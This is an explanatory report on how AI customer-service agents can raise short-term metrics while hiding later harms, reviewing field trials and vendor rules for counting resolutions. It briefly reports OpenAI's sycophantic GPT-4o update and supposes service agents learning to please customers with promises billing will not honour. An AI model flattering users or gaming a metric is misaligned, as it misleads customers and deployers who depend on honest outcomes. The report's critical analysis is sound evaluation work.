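# Detecting slow harms when AI agents improve short-term service metrics

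## What short-term metrics measure and how a gain can hide a later loss

Many companies now use AI agents for part of their customer service. These agents carry out tasks themselves, such as handling a refund request from the first message to the payment, rather than advising a human worker. Companies usually judge them by figures that arrive within days. For example, a hypothetical broadband company with 200,000 customers puts an AI agent on its chat line. Within a month, the average time spent on a contact falls from ten minutes to five, and the share of contacts recorded as solved rises from 70% to 80%. Six months later, the share of customers leaving each month has risen from 1.5% to 1.8%, which is 600 more departures a month. The company does not know whether the agent caused the increase.

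The fall from ten minutes to five was in the company's handle time, the time spent dealing with one customer contact. The resolution rate is the share of contacts recorded as solved, under whatever rule the company or its vendor uses. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a software firm that measured its support workers by these two numbers and a customer survey, as is standard in the industry. The use of AI agents has added another measure, containment, which is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human worker. A contact that the agent passes to a human is called an escalation. Containment is easy to confuse with resolution. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting what operational changes do to a company, defines containment as the calls that a voice agent resolves without staff. The looser definition also counts customers who hang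 up in frustration.

A repeat contact is a further contact about the same problem within a set period, often seven days. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, used seven days on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and found that 43% of chats led to a repeat contact. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another experiment in Alibaba's customer service, counts returns within ten minutes and then up to three days, so a return on day five would count only in the first study.

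Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period. It is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes only some time after the event that caused it.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot show cause

Churn at the broadband company rose by 0.3 percentage points after the agent arrived. That rise has two parts:

change in churn = effect of the agent + change that would have happened anyway

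The company's records contain only the total. A rival may have cut its prices in the spring, or a large batch of contracts may have run out. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, treats a before-and-after comparison as valid only if the programme was the sole influence on the outcome over the period. Few businesses could meet that condition for any six months. The company lacks a counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as a statistical description of what would have happened in an alternative scenario, here the same six months without the agent.

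A raw before-and-after comparison can also overstate a gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied support workers, some of whom were given a tool that suggested replies, which is an assistant rather than an AI agent in the sense used here. Workers who got the tool solved about 2.0 chats an hour before and 2.5 afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for the calendar month, the individual worker and the worker's experience, the gain was 0.3 chats an hour, or 15.2%. Some of the raw improvement came from people getting better at their jobs. A chart of the data in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows that workers who never had the tool also improved, to around 2.6 solved chats an hour at ten months, compared with about 3.2 for those who had it.

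Comparing customers who used the agent with customers who did not also doesn't help much, because customers choose which group they are in. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Users who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users encounter more of these problems and are also more likely to stay.

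Random assignment removes both difficulties. Suppose the broadband company had randomly assigned customers to the agent or the old service, keeping a tenth on the old service as a holdout. The rival's price cut would affect both groups equally, so its effect would cancel out when the company subtracted one churn rate from the other. Suppose 1.8% of customers with the agent leave each month. If the holdout also loses 1.8%, the agent did not raise churn. If the holdout loses 1.5%, the agent raised monthly churn by 0.3 percentage points. If the holdout loses 2.0%, the agent lowered it by 0.2 points, and the before-and-after comparison had the wrong sign.

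Even with a holdout, chance leaves any two groups slightly different, more so when they are small. The holdout customers must also keep getting the same service as before the agent was introduced. If the agent takes half the queue and human workers then answer holdout customers faster, the holdout no longer shows what service would be like without the agent. Statisticians call this interference.

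Randomizing workers rather than customers also limits what an experiment can detect. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers, of whom 302 supervised an AI agent and 345 handled every chat themselves. This design is sound for measuring what the agent does to a chat but poor for measuring whether it drives customers off the platform, because the same customer could reach workers from both groups on different days.

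### Short-run and long-run effects

A well-run experiment establishes what caused a difference during the experiment, but not how long the difference will last. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 15 online platforms, defines the short-run effect as the effect on enrolled users after seven days, or after the length of a typical experiment. It defines the long-run effect as the effect on the user population after some longer time, which depends on the setting. Typical experiments on these platforms last from three days to three months.

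An effect can fade, grow or change sign between those two points. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an effect that faded in a Microsoft application, in an experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. One group saw a special page about new features the first time they opened the updated application, which should have reduced views of the regular page. The effect changed measurably during the first week and was no longer significant by the end of the third. Alibaba's experiment ran for 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all its workers the next day, which left no comparison group for estimating a long-run effect.

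In the broadband case, handle time fell to five minutes and stayed there, so the effect never changed sign. The loss appeared in a different measure, and the company could have tested handle time for years without finding it. A test can therefore miss a harm by ending too early or by tracking a metric the harm doesn't affect.

### Five routes from an early gain to a later loss

Sometimes a metric measures the wrong thing from the start. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked more useful by comparison. In customer service, a person who gives up on an unhelpful chat after two minutes lowers the average handle time and, if silence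 counts as success, raises the resolution rate. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) offers some support for this, since customers in its simulated complaints tended to disengage earlier from the weaker agents. Because the customers were simulated, the finding shows that the pattern is possible but not how common it is among real customers.

Kohavi and colleagues dealt with Bing's problem by breaking the total into factors and asking which way each ought to move. More visits per user were good. More queries per visit were probably bad, provided that people were finding what they wanted. The same trick works on handle time:

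time per problem = handle time per contact × contacts per problem

The total time spent on support contacts is the average handle time multiplied by the number of contacts. If the agent halves handle time but doubles the number of contacts, the total stays the same, even though the company's chart of handle time shows a 50% improvement.

Customers may also take months to learn what to expect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured this on Google's search pages. People's willingness to click on adverts rose or fell with the quality of the adverts they had seen, and approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve. A short test might suggest that more adverts bring in more money. Google's long studies suggested the opposite on smartphones, and the company cut the number of adverts there by about half over two years,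 with good results for users and the business. Something similar plausibly happens with help desks. A customer might forgive one wrong answer about a late parcel and write again, but stop asking after the third and shop elsewhere.

When users learn slowly, a short test can miss most of the effect. Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper put the half-life of some effects on social media at around a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect on daily use takes a month to appear. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a two-week test catches a little over a quarter of it. A test with enough customers to detect the full loss may therefore fail to detect the part that appears within two weeks.

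In other cases customers have already decided to leave but cannot yet do so. Sigerson and colleagues note that retention is hard to measure in ordinary tests when people decide at fixed renewal dates. A broadband customer with a twelve-month contract who decides in February to leave will look loyal until the contract ends in November. If renewal dates fall evenly through the year, only about 4% of such customers reach one during a two-week test, and the other 96% would count as retained however badly the agent had treated them. Habit can also delay leaving. Moving a bank account is a nuisance, and an annoyed customer may put it off for a year.

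Extra work can also fall on people whose time the metric doesn't count. An AI agent that asks customers to gather and re-enter their own paperwork will have short chats, while the customer spends an evening on the paperwork and branch staff deal with the forms that come back wrong. *RehearsalBench* simulates a version of this by assuming, without measurements, that a call the voice agent fails to resolve reaches staff later and takes them up to 90 seconds longer. Wang and colleagues found that chats the monitoring software escalated because the problem was beyond the AI agent lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that a human handled throughout. That figure includes the AI agent's share of the conversation, and part of the gap may reflect harder problems, because the researchers matched the chats on recorded characteristics instead of assigning them at random. Workers who supervised the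 agent did get slightly higher ratings on the chats they still handled alone, probably because they had more attention to give them.

The last and best-known route is Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* quotes the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Handle time and resolution rate may track good service reasonably well while people only record them. Once pay or training depends on them, there is an incentive to improve the numbers by any available means, including some that do nothing for the customer. For example, a manager can earn a bonus for containment by moving the "speak to a person" button three menus down. Managers at the firm in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and resolution rate made up 20% to 40% of a typical support worker's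 pay.

This can happen without anyone cheating. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement of research on variants of Goodhart's law, lists four mechanisms. The simplest is that selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. A deployer that tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest resolution rate is selecting partly for better performance and partly for failures that the rule doesn't catch.

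The agent itself can adapt to the measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users in an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions) seemed to like the model, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. The company's early assessment was that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. This harm came to light within days, but it could take much longer to discover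 that a service agent has learned to please customers at the end of a chat by making promises that the billing system will not carry out.

### Gains that last

But short-term gains are often real and lasting, and the platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly regard outright reversals as rare. At Bing, a small change to advert headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. *Introduction and Motivation* reports that the team confirmed the gain by repeating the experiment several times over a long period. The improvement that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and held steady to the end of their data, with no meaningful change in customer satisfaction.

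Deployers therefore need to measure a later outcome to tell the two cases apart, because handle time and resolution rate can look identical in both. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that converse by speech, describes a field experiment in which a voice agent conducted job interviews. The number of job offers rose. The researchers also followed the applicants into work and found that more of them started the job and more of them stayed, with no fall in measured productivity.

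## What controlled studies of AI agents have found

Researchers have run controlled trials of AI in chat support, debt collection, recruitment and online sales, testing systems that date from between 2021 and 2026. Follow-up periods varied widely. At Alibaba, the last measurement came seven days after the chat. In a study of debt collection in China, it came almost a year after the first call and still showed a small loss.

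### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba developed its customer-service agent in May 2024 using a large language model. The agent worked out what a customer wanted from order records and earlier chats, asked questions to fill the gaps, and followed the same standard procedures as the human workers. Alibaba let it handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. A human worker supervised each of these chats, and two programs monitored them, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests outside the agent's scope. The worker took over if either program raised an alarm, or earlier if the chat seemed to be going wrong.

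Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, and the chat total appears to include the two-week baseline period before it. The researchers measured how results changed for workers who had the agent and subtracted the change for those who did not. Because Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random, these differences are the most reliable numbers in the paper.

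| | All chats | Chats eligible for the agent | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +0.3 points (not significant) | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.41 | +0.09 |

Across all chats, service got slightly faster and no worse. But ratings fell by 0.412 points in the eligible chats and rose by 0.091 in the other chats, which were sixteen times as common. The overall result therefore depends on how much of the work the agent does. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would fall once eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total.

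Workers with the agent also switched away from the other chats less often, which supports the earlier suggestion that they had more attention to give. Pay may have helped too, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on the chats that humans handled alone and apparently none on the eligible ones. This gave workers a reason to put more effort into the chats they handled alone.

The change in repeat contact was not statistically significant, but in the eligible chats the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. Either way, the change is small next to the overall rate of 43%, but the trial doesn't show that the agent had no effect on repeat contact.

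### Results by type of escalation

The researchers also studied what happened after the agent failed. The experiment had not randomly assigned which chats would fail, so the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats that the agent had started with one that a human in the other group had handled throughout. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past record.

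| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| A program escalated it as beyond the agent's range | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| A program escalated it because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
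| The supervising worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The durations in this table differ from those in the paper, which treats changes in logarithms as if they were percentages. That does little harm when a change is small. For the chats that the agent finished alone, though, the paper's 64.6% fall is really about 48%. (The 16.8% in the first table would become 15.5%.)

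Chats that the agent finished alone would score well on most companies' service metrics. They needed no human worker, took about half the time and led to no more repeat contacts than usual. Yet customers rated them almost a point lower. Weighting the four rating changes by their share of chats gives an average fall of 0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate, and about two-thirds of that fall comes from chats the agent finished alone. Because customers did not come back more often with the same problem, Wang and colleagues think they disliked the agent's manner. That is plausible, but some customers may not have come back because they had given up.

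The figures for frustrated customers probably exaggerate the harm the agent caused. The researchers grouped the agent's chats by how they turned out, but could match them to human-handled chats only on how they began. Every agent chat in the frustrated group had therefore gone badly, while its human-handled match may have gone well. Some of those customers would have lost patience with a human too. For chats the agent finished alone, the bias should run the other way because nothing in them triggered an alert, so the selection of chats is less likely to explain their low ratings.

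Human workers also put less effort into chats they took over when customers were frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical, and a language model that scored the transcripts rated them less proactive. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Escalations involving frustrated customers also tended to come late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier and their results suffered less, though they may have picked the chats they thought they could save.

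The agent is now more than two years old, and newer models would probably complete more than 35% of such chats without help. They might not prevent the fall in ratings, though, because ratings fell even where the agent completed the job.

### Why 17 days could not show an effect on retention

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether customers stayed with Taobao, and a 17-day trial would have been too short to show much about it. Customers in the matched chats had used the platform for seven or eight years on average. They had contacted support two to three times in the first seven months of 2024, or about once every eleven weeks. At that rate, most would have met the agent at most once during the trial, so it would have missed customers who lose faith only after several poor answers.

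Even a much longer trial might have found no slow harm at that level of use. With 5.8% of chats eligible, a customer with an average mix of problems would encounter the agent about once in four years. Until Alibaba gave the agent more of the work, customers would have had few encounters that could slowly erode their trust. This is a reason to measure again after an agent's share of the work grows, not only after its launch.

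The lower ratings are a warning, but they don't measure how many customers Alibaba lost. A customer may resent a curt chat about a refund and still shop there for years because the prices are good. To estimate lost customers from the 0.412-point difference in ratings, Alibaba would need to know how many people leave because of a bad chat, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Debt collection, followed for a year

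*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had the long follow-up that the Taobao trial lacked. It studied an online lender in China that uses both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI was primitive by current standards. It sorted a borrower's replies into seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic. The debts in the study became overdue from April 2021 through November 2022.

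The lender assigned debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining to AI callers more or less permanently, and passed larger debts to human callers by the sixth day. Debts just below and just above this cutoff should otherwise be similar, so the researchers compared them, a method known as regression discontinuity. After 30 days, the lender had recovered 73% of the overdue amount just below the cutoff and 82% just above it. After 360 days, the gap had narrowed from 9 percentage points to about 5. The AI kept calling almost twice a day all year while the human callers called less often, which may partly explain the narrowing.

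These were small debts, and the AI never stopped calling. The lender's own randomised test is better evidence on whether a harm can outlast its cause. It covered 147,424 larger debts of people who were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of the debts from day 2 to day 5 of being late, and humans took over on day 6. Humans handled the other half from the start.

By day 5 the lender had recovered 38.9% of the overdue money from the AI group and 51.0% from the human group, a gap of 12 percentage points. Once humans took over, the gap shrank to 2.3 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30. After 360 days it was still 0.7 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. The lasting loss was largest among borrowers with good credit scores.

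Repayments were also lower with the AI from the first week, so no early gain in repayments hid a later loss. The early benefit was a saving on wages. When the researchers subtracted the callers' pay, the gap after a year was no longer significant if every debt counted equally, and it was 0.4 points if larger debts counted for more. The savings therefore covered a good part of the loss on the original payment. The study adds to the Taobao results by providing evidence that a harm can persist for almost a year after the company has removed its cause.

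The harm also extended to payments that the AI had not yet called about. Of the borrowers who had heard from the AI, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of the others. The difference was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the calls had alienated people from the company. But the lender kept borrowers in their original group if they fell behind again, so someone in the AI group who missed the next payment would usually have heard from the AI again. The first missed payment is the cleanest evidence of a lasting effect from four days of calls, because later missed payments may partly reflect these new calls.

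The researchers focus on borrowers' promises to explain the AI's shortfall. Of the borrowers who answered a first call on day 2, 44% promised to pay when the AI called and 65% when a human did. These figures are not quite comparable, since a human caller could also count a promise to pay the next day. Whether borrowers kept their promises is more informative: 34% of those who had promised the AI paid that same day, against 54% of those who had promised a human. People may feel less bad about breaking a promise to a machine. Human callers also rang more often and talked for longer, but the researchers estimate that the longer wait between the AI's calls explains only a small part of its shortfall.

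To test whether the lasting harm was specific to AI or would follow any weak start, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first human call came at a weekend, when calls work less well. These borrowers repaid 1.5 points less on the first day, but the difference vanished within the week. A first call from an inexperienced human also showed no lasting effect. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because both kinds of human call were still far better than the AI's. The weekend comparison is also much too imprecise to detect the loss of about 0.1 points after a year that would be expected if the lasting loss were a fixed fraction of the early one.

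The lender upgraded its AI several times during the study. The largest improvement added 3 points to what the AI collected in the first five days, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced the lasting damage. All these versions were scripted callers, so the finding may not apply to an agent that can hold a conversation.

### AI assistance for human workers

Trials of AI that helps human workers have produced better results. Seven months before the agent trial, Alibaba tested an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* covers four weeks from 23 January 2024 and 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and total chat length by 1.1%, and raised ratings by 0.042 points. The rating gain was small,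 but workers used the suggestions in only about 29% of their chats on an average day, and the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.184 points.

Repeat contact within three days did not change. *Generative AI in Action* attributes this to the assistant giving workers no new power to fix problems. They could diagnose a late refund faster and explain it more kindly, but the refund rules stayed the same. This reasoning also fits the Taobao agent, which followed similar procedures. Ratings rose with the assistant and fell with the agent, while repeat contact barely changed in either trial. A company that tracked only one of these measures could therefore have missed what changed.

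Some workers did worse despite the average gain. Among the fifth of workers with the highest prior ratings, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contact by 0.9 percentage points. These workers began to spend more time in other chats and kept customers waiting. Among the fifth with the lowest prior ratings, access raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points.

Both rating figures may be too large. Workers who score badly one month tend to improve the next month anyway, and those who score well tend to slip. The estimated gain for the bottom fifth is almost identical to the raw rise in their ratings, 0.80 points, so it can include very little correction for improvement they might have made anyway. The rise in repeat contact among the best workers is less likely to be inflated in this way, because the researchers did not use repeat contact to sort workers.

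Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a longer trial of a similar tool, with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Judging by the paper's identification number, they probably submitted it in 2022, so the tool would be at least four years old. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with the tool replied 22% faster, wrote more messages and showed more empathy. Customers who came to cancel a subscription ended up in a noticeably better mood, because the tool helped workers find out why they were leaving and suggest alternatives.

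Customers who had complained before were barely happier, because their trouble came from faults such as repeated delivery failures, which better wording could not fix. Companies judge support partly by response time, but very fast replies from a human reduced trust among customers who had already failed to get help from a chatbot, because they suspected another bot. Slower replies restored some of that trust.

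Although the trial was long, the gains the Institute describes are in the conversations themselves, such as improvements in the customer's tone. A customer who calms down while trying to cancel may still cancel the next day.

### Job interviews and recruits who stayed

The job-interview experiment mentioned earlier, from Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), tested an AI agent on a task whose results take longer to appear. A recruiter's choice can be judged only after the new worker has started the job and either stayed or left. Jabarian and Henkel worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Their trial registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), lists a start date of March 2025.

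In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review with figures from a later version of the paper, puts the 30-day increase at 18%.

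These numbers are counts per applicant, so they don't show that the AI found more loyal workers. If 18% more people start and 17% or 18% more are still there a month later, then those who started were about as likely to stay in either group. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human* adds that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people the employers dismissed. This is still good news for a company worried about slow harm, because the obvious fear was that the AI would fill jobs faster with people who soon left, and that did not happen over the first month.

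In a September 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) suggest that AI interviews give decision-makers a clearer picture of applicants because the AI covers the same ground with everyone. When a firm spreads thousands of interviews over many recruiters, interview quality varies, and some apparent differences between applicants come from the interviewers. The AI's consistency removes part of that noise.

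The agent also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones. A firm that counted only the hours saved on interviewing would have missed the extra review time. The trial covers one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job, and a month is a short time to judge a hire.

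### Newer systems and longer trials of selling

Several trials of AI in sales and marketing have included some measure of later harm. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in seven parts of an online retailer's business in 2023 and 2024. The effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a 16.3% increase. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, and returns and ratings did not get worse. But the comparison group for that chatbot had no service at all, so there was much less for it to make worse than if it had replaced a person.

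Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, looked more directly at people leaving. During the 2025 tax season, they compared an AI agent that chose messages for each customer of a financial app with the app's usual rule-based campaigns. Over two months, customers in the agent's group unsubscribed from messages 21% less often. Unsubscribing is a much smaller step than leaving the app, however. Both researchers also work for Aampe, which works on this kind of messaging.

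*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of a much more recent system called Javo, a sales agent that talks to visitors on shopping, travel and service websites. Between 1 May and 30 September 2026, the trial assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a similar agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's own human chat staff. Returning visitors stayed in the same group throughout, for up to 153 days.

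Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. The trial also had limits, set in advance, on returns, cancellations and complaints, which would catch an agent that sells people things they don't want. None of the three rose. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without it. The revenue figure excluded refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after the trial ended.

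The agent, Javo, performed about as well as human staff. Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or left their details as a serious prospect, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a human. Average satisfaction was 4.42 out of five for Javo and 4.43 for humans. The plan counted Javo as no worse than humans if its true shortfall was unlikely to exceed 10%, while the results use a stricter limit of 7%. Javo meets both limits, since the data rule out a shortfall of more than about 5%. A bigger weakness is that this comparison leaves out everyone who never opened the chat. About 8% of visitors wrote to Javo and 5.8% to a human, so the two groups of chatters may have differed from the start.

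Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. One result especially needs an outside check. Javo's revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's but only 10.0% higher than with no agent. If those figures are right, the GPT-5.2 agent earned the sites about 6% less per visitor than having no agent, which would be a serious harm from a capable model with the same tools.

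The trial's clear strength as evidence about slow harms is that revenue per visitor counts every order during the five months, so a buyer who felt misled and never came back would lower the figure. This works best for people who arrived early, since someone who first visited in mid-September had only two weeks to return before the trial ended.

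## Checking what counts as a resolved contact

In these trials, researchers chose their own measures and applied them to both groups. Most deployers instead start with a dashboard, whose main figure is often a resolution rate that the vendor's software calculates under the vendor's own rule. A deployer should check that figure before looking for slower harms, because the check takes weeks rather than months, needs no holdout, and may show that part of the early gain never happened.

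### How vendors count a resolution

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, complains that definitions of a resolution vary wildly across the market. Its competitor Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), Intercom's guide to these charges, lists two ways for a chat to qualify. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom therefore also charges when a frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help.

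Intercom has some safeguards. Silence after a greeting or a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution. When Fin detects frustration, it passes the customer to a human by default, and Intercom doesn't charge for the contact. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period.

Some deployers set Fin to collect information before it transfers anyone, and a customer who then asks for a person and goes quiet still counts as resolved. The guide for companies that use Fin with another firm's helpdesk has no such exception, and it sets the period of silence at 24 hours. A reply from a human worker doesn't cancel a resolution unless the customer asked for more help. Intercom had told users otherwise at an event and corrected itself after a complaint from a user called bosbeest, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

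Zendesk also uses a language model to check whether the agent met the customer's request. Under rules it introduced on 18 May 2026, the model reviews the conversation once the customer has been silent for 72 hours. A chat that passes is a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the deployer's allowance, while one that fails is a "contained resolution" and uses up none. SparrowDesk (2026), a third vendor, also counts silence as success, but counts a thank-you as success only if the customer writes nothing more for 24 hours.

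| What the customer does after an answer | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it helped | Resolved, $0.99 | Verified if the language model agrees |
| Leaves without a word | Resolved, $0.99 | Verified if the language model agrees, otherwise contained |
| Asks for a person | Normally not resolved, no charge | Escalated, no charge |
| Says nothing, then phones a week later | Resolution stands | Resolution stands |

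The last row matters most for an audit. Suppose a customer asks on Tuesday about a missing parcel, hears that it will arrive on Friday, and phones the following Monday because it hasn't come. By then Zendesk's language model has probably marked the first conversation as resolved, since the answer was clear and polite. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the rules before May 2026, explains that the company counts each conversation separately, even when the same person makes contact through different channels. Intercom's refund wouldn't apply either, because the customer phoned instead of returning to the original chat.

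### What payment per resolution rewards

There is a good case for paying vendors for verified resolutions. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* (2026) argues that this aligns the vendor's commercial model with business outcomes. A vendor that charged for every conversation would earn as much from an agent that failed as from one that worked.

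But the vendor is paid for every contact its rule counts as resolved. Intercom earns $0.99 when a customer goes silent after an answer, but nothing when the customer goes silent after a clarifying question or, normally, asks for a person. The vendor therefore gains slightly when the agent answers a question it should first have clarified, or when customers find it hard to reach a human. There is no evidence here that Intercom designs Fin to exploit this, and its free transfers for frustrated customers work in the opposite direction.

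Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that a vendor has a conflict of interest when its own AI decides which conversations the agent resolved and the result affects the bill. This criticism applies to Zendesk's verified tier and, in part, to the remedy on the same page, a quality score that Fin's AI assigns to every conversation.

The deployer pays the bill, so it has a reason to dispute doubtful resolutions. The manager who bought the agent may not share that reason, especially if the manager's own targets include the resolution rate. In that case, the vendor and the manager both prefer to have more contacts counted as resolved.

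### Customers who give up silently

Some customers who say nothing are satisfied, and others have given up. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chat services run by human workers. It defines silent abandonment as leaving the queue without closing the chat window. The company then assigns a worker to someone who has already left, and may record that customer as served.

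The researchers first used message times to find the doubtful cases, in which a customer wrote while waiting and sent nothing after a worker joined. Across 17 companies, these cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations and averaged 22%. These figures are upper limits on silent abandonment, because some of these customers read the worker's answer and left satisfied.

To separate the two groups, the researchers needed the text of the conversations, which they obtained from an American telecommunications company that handled about 333,000 conversations in May 2017. The company recorded 5.1% of customers as abandoning the queue, and another 24.4% were doubtful. The researchers read a random sample of 650 doubtful conversations and labelled each customer as served or gone. They then trained a statistical model on most of these labels, using the words in the chat, the customer's wait and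 the time the worker spent. Customers who had left tended to write more urgently. The model classified 51.8% of all doubtful conversations as abandoned, which raised the company's total abandonment rate from 5.1% to 17.7%.

That estimate is probably a little high. In testing, the model correctly flagged 85% of the customers who had left, but also wrongly flagged 24% of those who had been served. Correcting for both errors lowers the total to about 16%. In the hand-labelled sample, 308 of the 650 customers had left, which implies almost the same total, 16.7%, without any model. A deployer that only wants to know how common the problem is can therefore read a few hundred transcripts instead of using machine learning.

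An AI agent usually answers at once, so few customers will give up while waiting for it. They can still give up after a poor answer, which is harder to spot because the transcript shows a real exchange. Automated phone menus are a closer comparison than queues. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of customers abandoned one such system. That estimate came from splitting the times people stayed on the line into two overlapping patterns, one for people who got what they needed and one for people who gave up.

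A company that uses human workers has a financial reason to notice when customers have left a chat. At the telecommunications company, conversations with absent customers took up 15.3% of workers' chat capacity. An AI agent can wait for an absent customer at almost no cost, and if the rule counts silence as success, these conversations even improve the deployer's figures.

The software can also end a conversation before the customer has finished. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, studied 70,662 chats between customers and human workers at an American food-delivery company in late 2021. The system closed 27.3% of the chats automatically, and the researchers estimate that 19% of all chats were closed too early. If only automatic closures can come too early, about seven in ten of those closures did.

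The 19% is less certain than the abandonment estimate. The company's data had no customer identifiers, so the researchers searched for people who started a new chat by complaining that the system had cut them off. They matched each complaint by hand to a chat from the previous hour, which confirmed only 96 failures. Another 5,145 chats ended with thanks or another clear sign of success. About 93% of chats fitted neither group. The researchers estimated the total with a method that extrapolates from a small set of labelled cases to a large unlabelled one. Such methods usually assume that the labelled cases are typical of their kind, and people who come back to complain may not be.

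The same study gives a reason to test any automatic verifier. A language model trained on the company's labelled chats predicted well whether service was complete, while larger general-purpose models given only a written prompt did poorly. Newer models would probably do better, and a deployer can check this by having people judge a sample of chats and comparing their verdicts with the verifier's.

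### From 70% to 45.5%

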